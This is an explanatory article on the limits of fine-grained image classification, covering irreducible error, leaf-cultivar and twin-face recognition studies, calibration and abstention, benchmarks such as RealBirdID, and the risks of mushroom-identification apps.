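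For two classes, this is one minus the accuracy ceiling worked out for laptops and notebooks. If a share $p(x)$ of the images that look like $x$ belong to class A, it equals

$$E^* = \text{average of } \min\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big) .$$

The laptop and notebook labels were arbitrary. Here every label is correct, and the information is missing from the image.

### The limit for one measurement

Imagine two shorebirds that differ only in bill length, and a classifier that estimates the length $x$ from a photograph. The estimates average $\mu_A = 35$ mm for species A and $\mu_B = 39$ mm for species B. Within each species they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 mm. If the species are equally common, the log-odds are

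$$\ln\frac{p_B}{p_A} = \frac{(x-\mu_A)^2-(x-\mu_B)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{\mu_B-\mu_A}{\sigma^2}\left(x-\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}\right) .$$

They are zero at the midpoint, 37 mm, so the best rule is to answer B above 37 mm and A below it. Let $d = (\mu_B-\mu_A)/\sigma$ be the distance between the averages in standard deviations. The midpoint is $d/2$ standard deviations from each average, and the share of each species on the wrong side of it is

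$$E^* = \Phi(-d/2) ,$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $t$.

| Distance between averages, $d$ | Least possible error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% |

The shorebirds have a $d$ of 2, so no classifier can get below 16% error on them. More training photographs would help a network place the cut at 37 mm, but it would still misclassify the birds of species A whose bills are longer than that.

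A second cue can lower the limit. If leg length also has a $d$ of 2, and varies independently of bill length within each species, the two sets of log-odds add up. The combined distance is

$$d = \sqrt{d_1^2+d_2^2} = \sqrt{8} \approx 2.83 ,$$

and the error falls from 16% to about 8%. Cues that vary together help less. If birds with long bills for their species also tend to have long legs, with a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 12%.

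Classes can be separable even when nobody can point to a difference between them. By the same formula, one cue with a $d$ of 0.5 gives 40% error, hardly better than guessing. But 64 independent cues of that strength have a combined $d$ of 4, which gives 2.3% error. A person comparing two leaves is unlikely to weigh 64 faint cues correctly, but a network trained on enough examples might.

### The limit belongs to the image

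Part of the 2 mm spread in the shorebird example may come from the photography. Suppose real bills vary by 1 mm within a species, and estimating their length from a distant photograph adds an error of about 1.7 mm. Independent spreads combine as the root of the sum of squares, so the total spread is about 2 mm. A closer photograph with an error of 0.5 mm would raise $d$ to about 3.6 and reduce the minimum possible error to 3.7%. With perfect measurement the error would still be 2.3%, because the longest bills of one species overlap with the shortest of the other. If the bird faces away from the camera and its bill is hidden, the error is 50%, the same as guessing.

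So the irreducible error depends on the birds and on the distance, angle, light and number of photographs. The claim that two species can't be told apart in photographs is safe only for photographs of a particular kind.

The formula doesn't include the abilities of the people looking at the pictures. If an expert is right half the time on two classes, the pictures may show no difference between them, or they may show one that the expert doesn't know how to use. To find out which, researchers need correct labels that don't depend on anyone recognising the class by eye.

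### Leaves that experts can't tell apart

Crop breeders have such labels because a seed's record identifies its cultivar, a variety that people have bred, even if the plant's leaves look ordinary. *Geometry-Guided Self-Supervision for Ultra-Fine-Grained Recognition with Limited Data* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes five collections of cotton and soybean leaf images, with labels taken from the seeds' identity numbers in a genetic repository. Some soybean cultivars differ by three genetic markers or fewer, and even experts struggle to tell types of cotton apart.

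Their network is called GAEor. Largely the same team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), also introduced DHCNet in *Divide-and-Conquer Approach to Holistic Cognition in High-Similarity Contexts with Limited Data*. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of both networks.

| Collection | Cultivars | Training images per cultivar | DHCNet | GAEor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton80 | 80 | 3 | 70.8% | 71.3% |
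| SoyLoc | 200 | 3 | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| SoyGlobal | 1,938 | 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| SoyGene | 1,110 | about 11 | 88.1% | 88.7% |
| SoyAgeing | 198 | 25 | 90.0% | 86.4% |

Random guessing would score 1.25% on Cotton80 and about 0.05% on SoyGlobal. The two networks' scores on Cotton80 differ by about one test image out of 240.

SoyAgeing has 25 training images across five growth stages, or about five per stage. DHCNet scored between 90.6% and 91.9% on the first four stages and 84.7% on the last. Every other method in the comparison also did worst on the last stage. The leaves may become less distinctive as the plants age, which would raise the irreducible error at that stage.

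Much of the useful information may be in the veins. Wang and colleagues show two soybean cultivars whose leaves have nearly the same texture but differently arranged veins. They designed GAEor to learn such arrangements:

1. The network marks the details that matter most for its answer, and the program stretches the image so that those details take up more of it.
2. The program takes the position with the strongest response as a centre, and calculates the distance and direction from there to the other strong positions.
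3. The network has to predict these distances and directions from its features, so the features must record how the details are arranged.
4. The program trains the features of the ordinary, unstretched image to match the new ones. At test time only the ordinary classifier runs.

GAEor trains the network to predict distance and direction. Compared with plain fine-tuning of the same network, this raised accuracy from 61.3% to 71.3% on Cotton80 and from 51.8% to 62.5% on SoyLoc. The gain disappeared when the network predicted horizontal and vertical positions instead. Those positions change when a leaf lies at a different angle, whereas GAEor's loss for direction tolerates rotation because it penalises only how much the errors vary across the leaf.

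DHCNet gets a similar benefit from scrambling. During training, it cuts one corner of each image, a quarter of the area, into pieces and shuffles them. Accuracy on Cotton80 was 70.8% with a quarter of the image shuffled, 65.4% with none and 63.3% with all of it. This fits the idea that the arrangement of the leaf's parts matters, since shuffling the whole image destroys that arrangement. But neither experiment isolates the effect of the veins, because the arrangement also includes the leaf's outline. Testing the networks on leaves with the veins blurred, or with the outline cropped away, would separate the two.

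### Could the field explain the score?

These results suggest that the leaf images contain far more information than experts can use. A classifier's error rate on new, correctly labelled images is an upper limit on the irreducible error, because the best possible classifier would do at least as well. For SoyAgeing that limit is about 10%, but it applies only to images like those in the collection, including any features that came from the field or the scanner.

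If all the cultivars grew in the same field and their leaves went through the same scanner, a network could not use the field or the scanner to tell them apart. It might still score lower on leaves from another farm, where different soil and weather change how leaves grow.

A network can use scanning conditions as a shortcut only if they differ between cultivars. Suppose that someone scanned the 200 SoyLoc cultivars in ten sessions of 20, and each session left a recognisable tint. A network that identified only the session would have to guess among its 20 cultivars, and would score 5%. That is ten times the 0.5% from pure guessing, but far below 65.8%. Both networks also trained on images with randomly altered colours, which makes a tint less useful.

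Growing each cultivar in a separate plot would be a more serious problem. Poor soil or insects could mark all the leaves from one plot, and a classifier could then identify the cultivar by recognizing the plot. Leaves from a single plant would have even more in common. With three training and three test images per cultivar, a few plants could easily supply them all.

Something besides the number of examples may also affect accuracy. Both networks did much better on SoyGlobal's 1,938 cultivars than on SoyLoc's 200, with three training images per cultivar in both. The SoyLoc cultivars may be more closely related, or the two sets of leaves may have been grown and scanned differently. The decisive experiment would be to grow the same cultivars again in another field, in random positions, and test the trained network on those leaves. The new leaves should have the same inherited vein patterns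 but would lack any marks left by the old plot.

### Identical twins

A photograph does not appear to show enough to tell identical twins apart. Their identities are known independently of their looks, since the twins can give their names.

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2022), Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested whether face recognition software could tell twins apart. They used 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins. Most of the pairs came from high-quality portraits taken at Twins Days, a festival in Ohio, between 2010 and 2018, and the other 152 came from lower-quality immigration photographs.

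The software compares two photographs by turning each face into a list of features and calculating how similar the lists are. If the similarity is above a threshold, it labels the pair "same person". The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that get this label. For each algorithm, the team chose the threshold that gave a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for unrelated people of the same sex. The table shows the results for five leading algorithms on the Twins Days portraits.

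| Photographs of | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% (by choice of threshold) |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 2.9–16.2% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78.3–84.8% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

The same algorithms failed to match two police photographs of the same person only about 0.2% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of same-person pairs and identical-twin pairs, error rates like these would give an accuracy of about 50%, no better than guessing. The software did tell a few identical twins apart, such as those who had differently shaped faces or wore hats.

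Raising the threshold enough to reject identical twins would also reject many genuine matches, because the twins scored about as high as two police photographs of the same person. Algorithms that were better at recognising people in general were no better at separating twins. A few inaccurate algorithms had low false match rates for identical twins, but they also failed to match photographs of the same person.

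### What people notice on a twin's face

In *A Study of Face Recognition of Identical Twins by Humans*, Biswas, Bowyer and Flynn gave people a similar task. They used photographs of 186 self-described identical twins who attended Twins Days in 2009, and cropped the pictures to the face so that hair and clothes couldn't help. In the first experiment, 23 volunteers saw each of 180 pairs of photographs for two seconds and judged whether it showed one person or twins. Half the pairs showed twins. The volunteers were right 78.8% of the time on average, with individual scores from 61% to 91%.

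In the second experiment, 25 volunteers could look at 100 pairs for as long as they liked. They were right 92.9% of the time, and at least one got every pair right. Accuracy was 95.0% on indoor photographs and 90.8% on outdoor ones, where the light varied.

When the volunteers answered correctly, they most often said that moles, scars and freckles had helped. The hardest pair of twins had no such marks, and only 60% of the volunteers got that pair right. The best commercial program that Biswas and colleagues tried gave two other pairs of twins almost the highest possible similarity score, but 88% of the volunteers told one pair apart and 100% told the other apart.

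These photographs therefore contained much of the information that separates the twins. By the argument used for the leaves, the irreducible error on this set was at most about 7%. It might be higher for photographs taken years apart, because these all came from one festival, where a pimple or sunburn could have helped people match two pictures of the same face.

The software had probably discarded the marks. Hanaoka and colleagues note that many networks shrink or compress their input to save time, which removes fine detail. The median distance between the eyes is 805 pixels in the Twins Days portraits and 42 pixels in the immigration photographs. An adult's eyes are about 63 mm apart, so a 2 mm mole is about 26 pixels wide in a typical portrait but barely more than one pixel wide in a typical immigration photograph. A network that shrinks the portrait to the same size as the immigration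 photograph loses the mole too.

Training adds to the problem, because a network can learn to separate unrelated people by face shape without recording details such as moles in its features. The developers had not claimed that their algorithms could separate twins. Hanaoka and colleagues mention a patented method from 2004 that reportedly could, by comparing skin texture. It needed images with about 120 pixels between the eyes.

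The NIST test also differs from classification with many labelled examples. The software got one photograph of each face and no training on the twins it compared. If a family labelled 500 photographs of each twin, a network trained on them could learn where each has a mole. The 99.5% false match rate is weak evidence of how well that network would do.

In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), who also works at NIST, still listed twins among the exceptions to the high accuracy of the best current algorithms. Grother rated software far above people at recognising strangers, but thought that people may do better on twins if the images are good enough. Separating twins is now one of NIST's benchmarks, and its *FRTE Demographics* page lists a "Twins Demonstration" among the current projects.

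A different kind of picture can remove the difficulty. When NIST analysed close-up images of the iris from the 2010 festival, two commercial programs rated identical twins no more similar than unrelated people. The fine pattern of the iris differs even between one person's left and right eyes, which have the same genes. An ordinary portrait of a brown-eyed person hardly shows that pattern, but iris cameras bring it out with infrared light.

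### Species identified by DNA

Whole species can look as alike as identical twins. The *Anopheles gambiae* complex, a group of African mosquitoes, includes some of the main carriers of malaria and species that mostly bite animals. Adults of several of these species look the same even to a specialist with a microscope, so laboratories use a DNA test to tell them apart.

That test can also label photographs. Someone photographs each mosquito, sends a leg to the laboratory and adds the species name to the photograph when the result comes back. A network can then train on labels that no person could have supplied from the photographs. If it reaches 80% pair accuracy on new specimens, the irreducible error for such photographs is at most about 20%, even if specialists do much worse. If several strong networks still score 50% after training on thousands of photographs, the pictures probably don't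 show the difference.

The source of the mosquitoes matters as much as it did for the soybeans. Laboratories breed them in colonies, usually of one species each, and a colony's food and temperature affect the insects' size. A network could therefore appear to distinguish the species when it had only learned to distinguish the colonies. A fair test would use wild mosquitoes of both species caught at the same sites, with the photographs taken in random order before anyone knew the DNA results. It would also need many specimens. With 100 test specimens, a network that only guesses will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 58% would be weak evidence that a network can tell the species apart.

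### Estimating the floor

In most projects nobody has DNA results for every image, but there are other ways to estimate the irreducible error.

One way to estimate $E^*$, the lowest error rate possible from the photographs alone, is to ask several experts to label the same photographs independently. If seven out of ten answer "common tern" and three answer "Arctic tern", and this split reflects the real odds, the best possible answer is wrong for 30% of such photographs. The estimate is the average of the smaller share over all the photographs, and calculating it doesn't require the correct labels.

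A small panel makes the estimate too low. If each expert is equally likely to assign a photograph to either of two classes, three experts will all agree by chance a quarter of the time and otherwise split two to one. The minority share therefore averages 25% instead of 50%. With ten experts, it averages 38%.

Even a large panel measures only what experts can identify from a picture. For cotton leaves, experts can identify much less than a network can, so the estimate would be too high. It would be too low if all the experts had learned the same unreliable field mark, because they would agree on wrong answers. The same limitation applies to photographs that experts decline to identify, like the unanswerable ones in RealBirdID.

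Another approach looks for pictures that are practically the same but have different labels. For two images that look like $x$, the chance that one is from class A and the other from class B is $2p(1-p)$. This is also the error rate of a simple rule that gives each test image the label of the most similar training image, provided that the two really are indistinguishable. If the rule's overall error is $R$, then for two classes

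$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R}}{2} \;\le\; E^* \;\le\; R .$$

If the nearest-neighbor error $R$ is 18%, the irreducible error is between 10% and 18%. The lower limit is more valuable because a classifier's success can only give an upper limit. But the lower limit holds only when the training set is large enough for the nearest image to be a true match. In a small set, the nearest image may differ in ways that matter, which raises $R$ and the lower limit with it. Photographs of the same individual in both the training and test sets reduce them.

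The floor $c$ of a learning curve is the easiest estimate to get of the error caused by the limits of the photographs, but it is often too high because wrong labels and weak features also raise it. Wang and colleagues' method had an error of 39.9% on the SoyGlobal leaves with a ResNet-50 and 18.8% with a newer transformer network. Treating the first figure as the limit of the photographs would have overestimated that limit by at least 21 points.

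It is therefore worth changing one thing at a time and checking whether the error falls.

| Change | What a lower error suggests |
|---|---|
| More training images of the same kind | The network had too few examples |
| A stronger network, full fine-tuning or larger input | The old features had lost the difference |
| Labels from DNA, seed records or another independent source | Some of the errors were in the labels |
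| Closer photographs, or views from another side | The old photographs did not show enough |

If only the last change helps, the photographs were probably the limit. That comparison is cleanest when someone photographs the same individuals both ways, because then only the view differs. For the shorebirds, this would mean taking one distant and one close picture of each of a few hundred birds, and training one classifier on each set. If the error fell from 16% to 4%, money would be better spent on a longer lens than on another ten thousand distant photographs.

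## Whether a classifier can tell when it should not answer

An ordinary classifier always outputs the listed class with the highest probability. If its classes are shorebird species, it will name one even when the bird's bill is hidden or the picture shows a teapot. A person with only a distant photograph of a shorebird can avoid a mistake by leaving the bird unnamed.

A classifier can give a high probability to a wrong class when the right one isn't on its list, because softmax compares the listed classes only with one another. Suppose a network has learned only the common tern and the Arctic tern, and is shown a Forster's tern, whose orange bill has a black tip much like the common tern's. If the bill puts the common tern's score 3 points above the Arctic tern's, the network outputs "common tern" with a probability of 95%.

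### Confidence and calibration

The simplest way for a classifier to abstain is to use a threshold. It takes the highest probability it gives any class as its confidence, and doesn't answer if that falls below, say, 90%.

For the threshold to mean what it appears to mean, the classifier has to be calibrated. Among all the answers it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ should be right:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c) = c .$$

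If only 70% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right, the classifier is overconfident. A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by a number $T$ before softmax, with $T$ fitted on labelled images held back from training. For two tern species with scores of 2.0 and 1.5, $T = 2$ changes the probabilities from 62% and 38% to 56% and 44%. Accuracy stays the same because the scaling never changes which class ranks first.

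Calibration isn't enough for a classifier to tell when it should not answer. Its confidence also has to be lower on the images it gets wrong than on those it gets right. A classifier that is right 88.4% of the time and has 88.4% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers.

Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 photographs of two similar species, and 200 of them don't show how the species differ. It is right on 98% of the 800 clear photographs and 50% of the unclear ones, or 88.4% overall. The table compares four ways of using the classifier.

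| Rule | Images answered | Errors | Accuracy on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 116 | 88.4% |
| Withhold 200 images at random | 800 | 93 | 88.4% |
| Withhold 160 unclear and 80 clear images | 760 | 34 | 95.5% |
| Withhold exactly the 200 unclear images | 800 | 16 | 98.0% |

Withholding answers at random reduces the number of errors only because the classifier answers less often. The imperfect rule in the third row achieves most of the possible benefit, so abstention doesn't have to be perfect to be useful.

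Training should teach a classifier to give low confidence on unclear images, but only if the training set includes such images with correct labels. Those labels would be split about 50:50, and the network's probabilities would match that split. Collections of Research Grade photographs mostly leave unclear images out.

### Falling back on a broader name

A classifier that can't identify a bird's species from a photograph can often still identify its genus, the next group up. Suppose it gives the common tern a probability of 48%, the Arctic tern 43% and Forster's tern 6%. All three belong to the genus *Sterna*, so the probability of *Sterna* is at least 97%. If the classifier answers only when the probability is at least 90%, it can't name the species but can answer "a *Sterna* tern".

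*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) describes a rule called climbing, which lets a classifier name a broader group when it is not confident of the species. The classifier starts with the most probable species. If that species' probability is below a threshold, the classifier moves up to the group that contains it and adds up the probabilities of all the species in that group. It keeps moving up until the total reaches the threshold.

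Since "living thing" would always be correct, the score has to penalise vagueness. Goren and colleagues define the coverage of an answer that includes $n$ of the $N$ listed classes as

$$1 - \frac{\ln n}{\ln N} .$$

If the list has 10,000 species, naming the species gives a coverage of 1, naming a genus of ten species gives 0.75, naming a group of 1,000 species gives 0.25, and answering "living thing" gives 0.

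The paper also gives a way to choose the threshold for a target accuracy. For each of $n$ labelled images held back for the purpose, the program finds the lowest threshold that would have produced a correct answer. It sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $(n+1)$ times the target, rounded up. With 999 images and a target of 95%, it takes the 950th threshold, and a new image from the same source then has about a 95% chance of a correct answer. The method works because moving from a correct answer to a broader class always gives another correct answer. For example, a common tern is also a *Sterna* tern and a bird.

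Goren and colleagues tested this on 1,115 networks trained on ImageNet. At targets of 90% and above, the average accuracy was within 0.02 points of the target. High targets made the answers much vaguer:

| Target accuracy | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 |

Plain abstention gives either the exact class or no answer. Compared with it, climbing to a broader class reduced the error, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 15% on ImageNet and by 24% for six networks trained on iNat2021. The larger gain on iNat2021 is plausible, because many mistakes between species are within the same genus.

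But the accuracy target is an average over all classes. In the earlier example of 200 bird species, a 95% target allows 500 errors, five times the number of tern images, so the classifier could get every tern wrong and still meet the target. A user who cares about terns should set the threshold on terns alone, which requires at least 99 labelled tern photographs for a 99% target. With fewer, the threshold's position would fall beyond the end of the sorted list.

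A related technique, conformal prediction, gives a set of species instead of a group. It uses held-back images to find a cutoff that the classifier's probability for the true species reaches 95% of the time, then lists every species that reaches that cutoff. For a doubtful tern, the answer might be "common or Arctic tern", which is more informative than a genus of about a dozen species. The same limits apply, since the 95% is an average and holds only for images like the held-back ones.

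Public identification services already use simpler versions of these ideas. iNaturalist adds up the scores of related species to find a "common ancestor", a broader group with a higher combined score. In an example from *AI training*, an early post about this work, a demonstration system scored a drawing 0.99 for bird, 0.92 for the woodpecker order and 0.75 for pileated woodpecker. According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, the service also pooled photographs of species with too few to train on, so that the model could at least learn their genus or family. Flora Incognita, a plant app, gives no name when its best score is below 0.2 and several names when it is between 0.2 and 0.7, according to *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys*.

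A classifier may give a broad answer for reasons other than doubt. In *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, to name the main object in pictures of cars and aircraft, without giving it a list of classes. Almost three quarters of its answers were correct but generic, such as "car". When they ran it 64 times on each picture and kept the best answer, the answers were much more specific, so the model could often name the exact type but usually didn't. Telling it to be specific produced more wrong answers. Rewarding answers during training for matching the specificity of the model's best attempt at the same picture made them more specific without adding errors.

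### RealBirdID

To find out whether a model abstains on the right photographs, researchers need photographs that really don't show the species. Lawrence and colleagues found them for RealBirdID in iNaturalist's discussions, where people often explain why they can't name a bird:

1. They collected 1.4 million bird observations, whether or not they were Research Grade, and kept the first picture of each.
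2. A program discarded pictures with no detectable bird or with very low technical quality, which left 410,000.
3. The researchers kept observations that had at least two contributors and a suggested genus, and dropped dead birds, eggs and feathers.
4. They searched the comments for phrases that gave a reason for the doubt, and kept observations that the community had not taken further than genus. This left 5,300.
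5. An expert with a field guide checked a subset, and the researchers used the corrections to refine the search.

The published set has 3,253 of these "unanswerable" pictures. The checked reasons were that the identification needs the bird's call, the angle or an obstruction hides the important parts, or the image is too poor. Crows and ravens are the largest group, followed by large gulls and kingbirds. The researchers added up to 200 Research Grade pictures of every species in the same genera. These 31,885 "answerable" pictures cover 3,442 species.

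The table shows results for the original BioCLIP and two multimodal language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable picture gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Species, answerable | Genus, answerable | Genus, unanswerable | Separation | Separation with range maps |
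|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% | 49.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% | 44.1% | 37.3% |

Separation ranged from 39% to 53% across the 16 models in the main comparison. SigLIP had the highest separation but named only 3.7% of the answerable species correctly. Larger models of the same family were better at naming birds but no better at separating the two sets.

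These numbers are poor, but confidence did help to predict which answers were right. When Lawrence and colleagues dropped the least confident answers, accuracy on the rest rose. Averaged over all possible cutoffs, it was 30.1% for BioCLIP and 21.5% for GPT-5, compared with 17.0% and 10.4% when no answers were dropped. Low confidence on answerable birds lowers the separation score, even though a model that can't name 83% of them should have low confidence on most.

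The mix of birds may also lower the separation scores. GPT-5 named the right genus for 58.6% of the unanswerable pictures and 45.6% of the answerable ones, so the unanswerable set seems to contain more familiar kinds of bird. Comparing answerable and unanswerable pictures within each genus would remove this difference.

The scores also don't show how well a classifier trained for this task would do. RealBirdID has no training set, and none of these models was trained on the benchmark's images (BioCLIP 2, which the researchers tested separately, had been trained on many of them). Goren and colleagues found that adding a linear probe trained on ImageNet to CLIP's frozen features improved its trade-off between error and coverage by 45% on average, compared with matching images to class names. Training on labelled birds might help in the same way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also date from 2025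 and were run at their lowest reasoning settings.

### What a range map adds

A birdwatcher who can't see a bird's bill can still rule out species that don't live nearby. Lawrence and colleagues gave the models the same advantage by using a program that estimates which species occur at a given longitude and latitude. If $g_k$ is 1 for species on the local list and 0 for all others, the new probabilities are

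$$p'_k = \frac{p_k\,g_k}{\sum_j p_j\,g_j} .$$

The models' average classification score, which gives credit for both species and genus, rose from 57 to 88 out of 100. Part of this gain came from the lists, which almost always contained only species of the correct genus. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024) reports a more realistic accuracy gain of up to 20% from adding a location model to the image model.

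Abstention improved much less. Average separation rose from 45.8% to 47.7%, but it fell for every multimodal language model. The formula suggests one reason. Suppose a classifier looks at a photograph of a crow and assigns 30% to the American crow, 25% to the fish crow, and the remaining 45% to crows from other continents. Once the map removes the foreign crows, the first two have 55% and 45%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier would have withheld its answer before but now gives one, although the two crows are nearly as hard to tell apart as they were. Anyone who adds a map therefore has to reset the threshold.

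Range maps can also help distinguish two similar species when the picture alone is not enough. If only one of them occurs in the region where the picture was taken, the location identifies the species. This does not work when the goal is to find strays outside their usual range.

### Asking the model to say so

A multimodal language model can also abstain in words, and a user may never see a probability. Lawrence and colleagues worded the same instruction in 15 equivalent ways and counted how often each model declined to name the species in the unanswerable pictures. When the instruction didn't mention abstaining, the models seldom declined, though InternVL3's rate could reasonably range from 3% to 23% depending on the wording. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%, while Gemma 3 stayed at about 1–2% whatever the instruction.

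A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the 67% could mean that Qwen2.5-VL got better at recognizing questions it should not answer, or only that it refused more often. Distinguishing the two would require its refusal rate on answerable pictures under the same instruction.

The reasons models gave were also unreliable. Models mostly gave image quality as the reason, even when the problem was the angle, and almost never gave the need to hear the bird's call. A user in the field needs the right reason to decide what to do next. If the picture is blurred, another photograph may help, but for some flycatchers it would be better to record the song.

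### Species missing from the list

A clear photograph can still show a species that the classifier does not cover. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTaxon*, tested whether a system that covers 10,000 iNaturalist species can recognise that a picture shows none of them. They first tried a confidence threshold on a large pretrained network, set so that accuracy on the listed species would fall by no more than a twentieth. It fell from 39.3% to 38.2%.

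They compared this with their own system, DeepTaxon, which finds the 16 listed species that look most like the new picture and retrieves four photographs of each. A multimodal language model then compares these with the picture and chooses one of the 16 or reports that none fits. Training examples for "none fits" were easy to make, because that was the correct answer whenever the search failed to find the right species. DeepTaxon named 60.1% of the listed species correctly. The table shows how often each method recognised that a picture showed something unlisted.

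| Unlisted pictures | Confidence threshold | DeepTaxon |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 92.9% | 99.9% |
| Cars | 77.0% | 99.8% |
| Food | 74.5% | 95.7% |
| Dogs | 33.1% | 42.9% |
| Flowers | 26.2% | 49.4% |
| Butterflies | 9.2% | 15.6% |

Both methods can reject a picture of a car, which looks like no listed species. Unlisted butterflies usually have a close relative on the list, and DeepTaxon gave about five out of six of them a listed name. Rejection is least reliable for unlisted species that look like listed ones, so a biologist relying on it to find new butterflies would miss most of them. The figure for dogs is based on only 175 pictures, but the pattern is clear without it.

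### Mushrooms and the cost of an error

Misidentifying a wild mushroom is more dangerous than putting a wrong name on a bird list, and people do rely on software to identify mushrooms. 张 (2026) reports in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* that a family of three in Guizhou, China, fell ill in July 2026 after eating a wild mushroom that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic. French poison specialists suspect that AI identification has caused a jump in cases in France, according to Yang (2026) in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*. Landais (2026) reports in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* that the French health agency ANSES had counted 700 mushroom poisonings between September and late October, but that total doesn't show how many of the people had used an app.

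The apps' accuracy makes the suspicion reasonable. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) tested three apps on photographs of 78 specimens sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia. An expert had identified each specimen.

| App | All specimens | Poisonous species | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
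| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

A later test covered 12 tools and close to 60 species. The best tool was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* in the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times. The tools compute a ranked list of probabilities but present a single name, so the user can't tell a near-certain answer from a guess. A photograph can also omit features needed for identification. Death caps and their relatives have a cup at the base of the stem, which a picture taken from above doesn't show, and no picture records the smell.

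How confident should an app be before it names an edible species? Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of withholding one. With confidence $p$, answering has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C$, so it is worthwhile only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{C} .$$

If a wrong name on a bird list is twice as bad as a blank, a classifier should name the bird only when the name is at least 50% likely to be right. If eating a death cap is 100,000 times as bad as throwing away an edible mushroom, it should call a mushroom edible only when that is at least 99.999% likely to be right.

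The decision to answer should also depend on the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. If an app gives an edible species 97% and the death cap 3%, the edible species is far ahead, but a 3% chance of a death cap is much too high for someone who plans to eat the mushroom. The program should therefore add up the probabilities of all the poisonous species and decline to answer if the total exceeds a set limit. Naming only the genus wouldn't help a cook, because the death cap's genus, *Amanita*, also includes edible species. But "possibly an *Amanita*" may be enough for a poisons centre to send someone to hospital.

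Top-1 accuracy counts all errors equally, even when some are more dangerous than others. *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms to Support the Prevention and Management*, a review of snakebite apps, describes a trial of snake-identification apps on 24 photographs. One app named two snakes correctly, found no snake in five pictures, named the wrong venomous species in seven, and labelled the snake nonvenomous in ten. Someone told the wrong venomous species will still go to a doctor, but someone told the snake is nonvenomous may not. Another app gave no wrong answers because it returned no result for any of the photographs, which made it useless.

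A threshold of 99.999% would also need evidence that the app is that reliable when its confidence is that high. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-e)^n$, which falls below 5% when $n$ is about $3/e$. Showing that the error rate is under 1 in 100,000 would therefore require identifying about 300,000 mushrooms without a mistake. A perfect score on 78 specimens would show only that the error rate was below about 4%.

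## How general-purpose vision-language models compare with trained classifiers

Someone who finds a mushroom can ask a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini to identify it from a photograph, instead of using a mushroom app. These assistants run on multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures of almost anything. If these models could tell similar classes apart as well as a trained classifier does, much of the work of collecting and checking labelled photographs would be unnecessary.

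### From a picture to a name

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring MLLMs for ultra-fine-grained agricultural classification*, describe the usual design, which has three parts:

1. An image encoder, typically a vision transformer trained in the same way as CLIP, turns the patches of the picture into lists of numbers.
2. A connector, often just a small network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for words.
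3. The language model takes in the converted lists along with the words of the question, and generates an answer piece by piece.

If a name consists of the pieces $t_1, \dots, t_m$, the model gives it the probability

$$P(\text{name}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(t_i \mid \text{image, question, } t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) .$$

In *AgriTaxon*, a 2026 benchmark of agricultural species, Google's Gemini 3 Pro identified a picture of the plant *Stylosanthes capitata* as *Stylosanthes humilis*. It got the genus right but missed the species, which depends on fine detail.

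A vision-language model can misidentify visually similar classes for three reasons. Its image encoder may not capture the difference between them. The encoder may capture the difference, but the model may fail to connect it to words and so give both classes the same answer. Or the model may not have learned the class names well enough, so that it can distinguish two species of tern but not tell which one is called the Arctic tern. A trained classifier has less trouble with the last two problems, because training fits its weights for each class directly to labelled pictures of that class.

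### Coarse questions and fine ones

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called FG-BMK, with about a million questions drawn from 13 fine-grained datasets. They tested InternVL3, released in 2025, on multiple-choice questions about CUB-200-2011. It chose correctly between broad groups, such as birds and insects, 99.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 90.8% when the choices were different genera, such as albatrosses and gulls, and to 61.2% when they were species of one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy also fell at finer levels for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both released in 2026.

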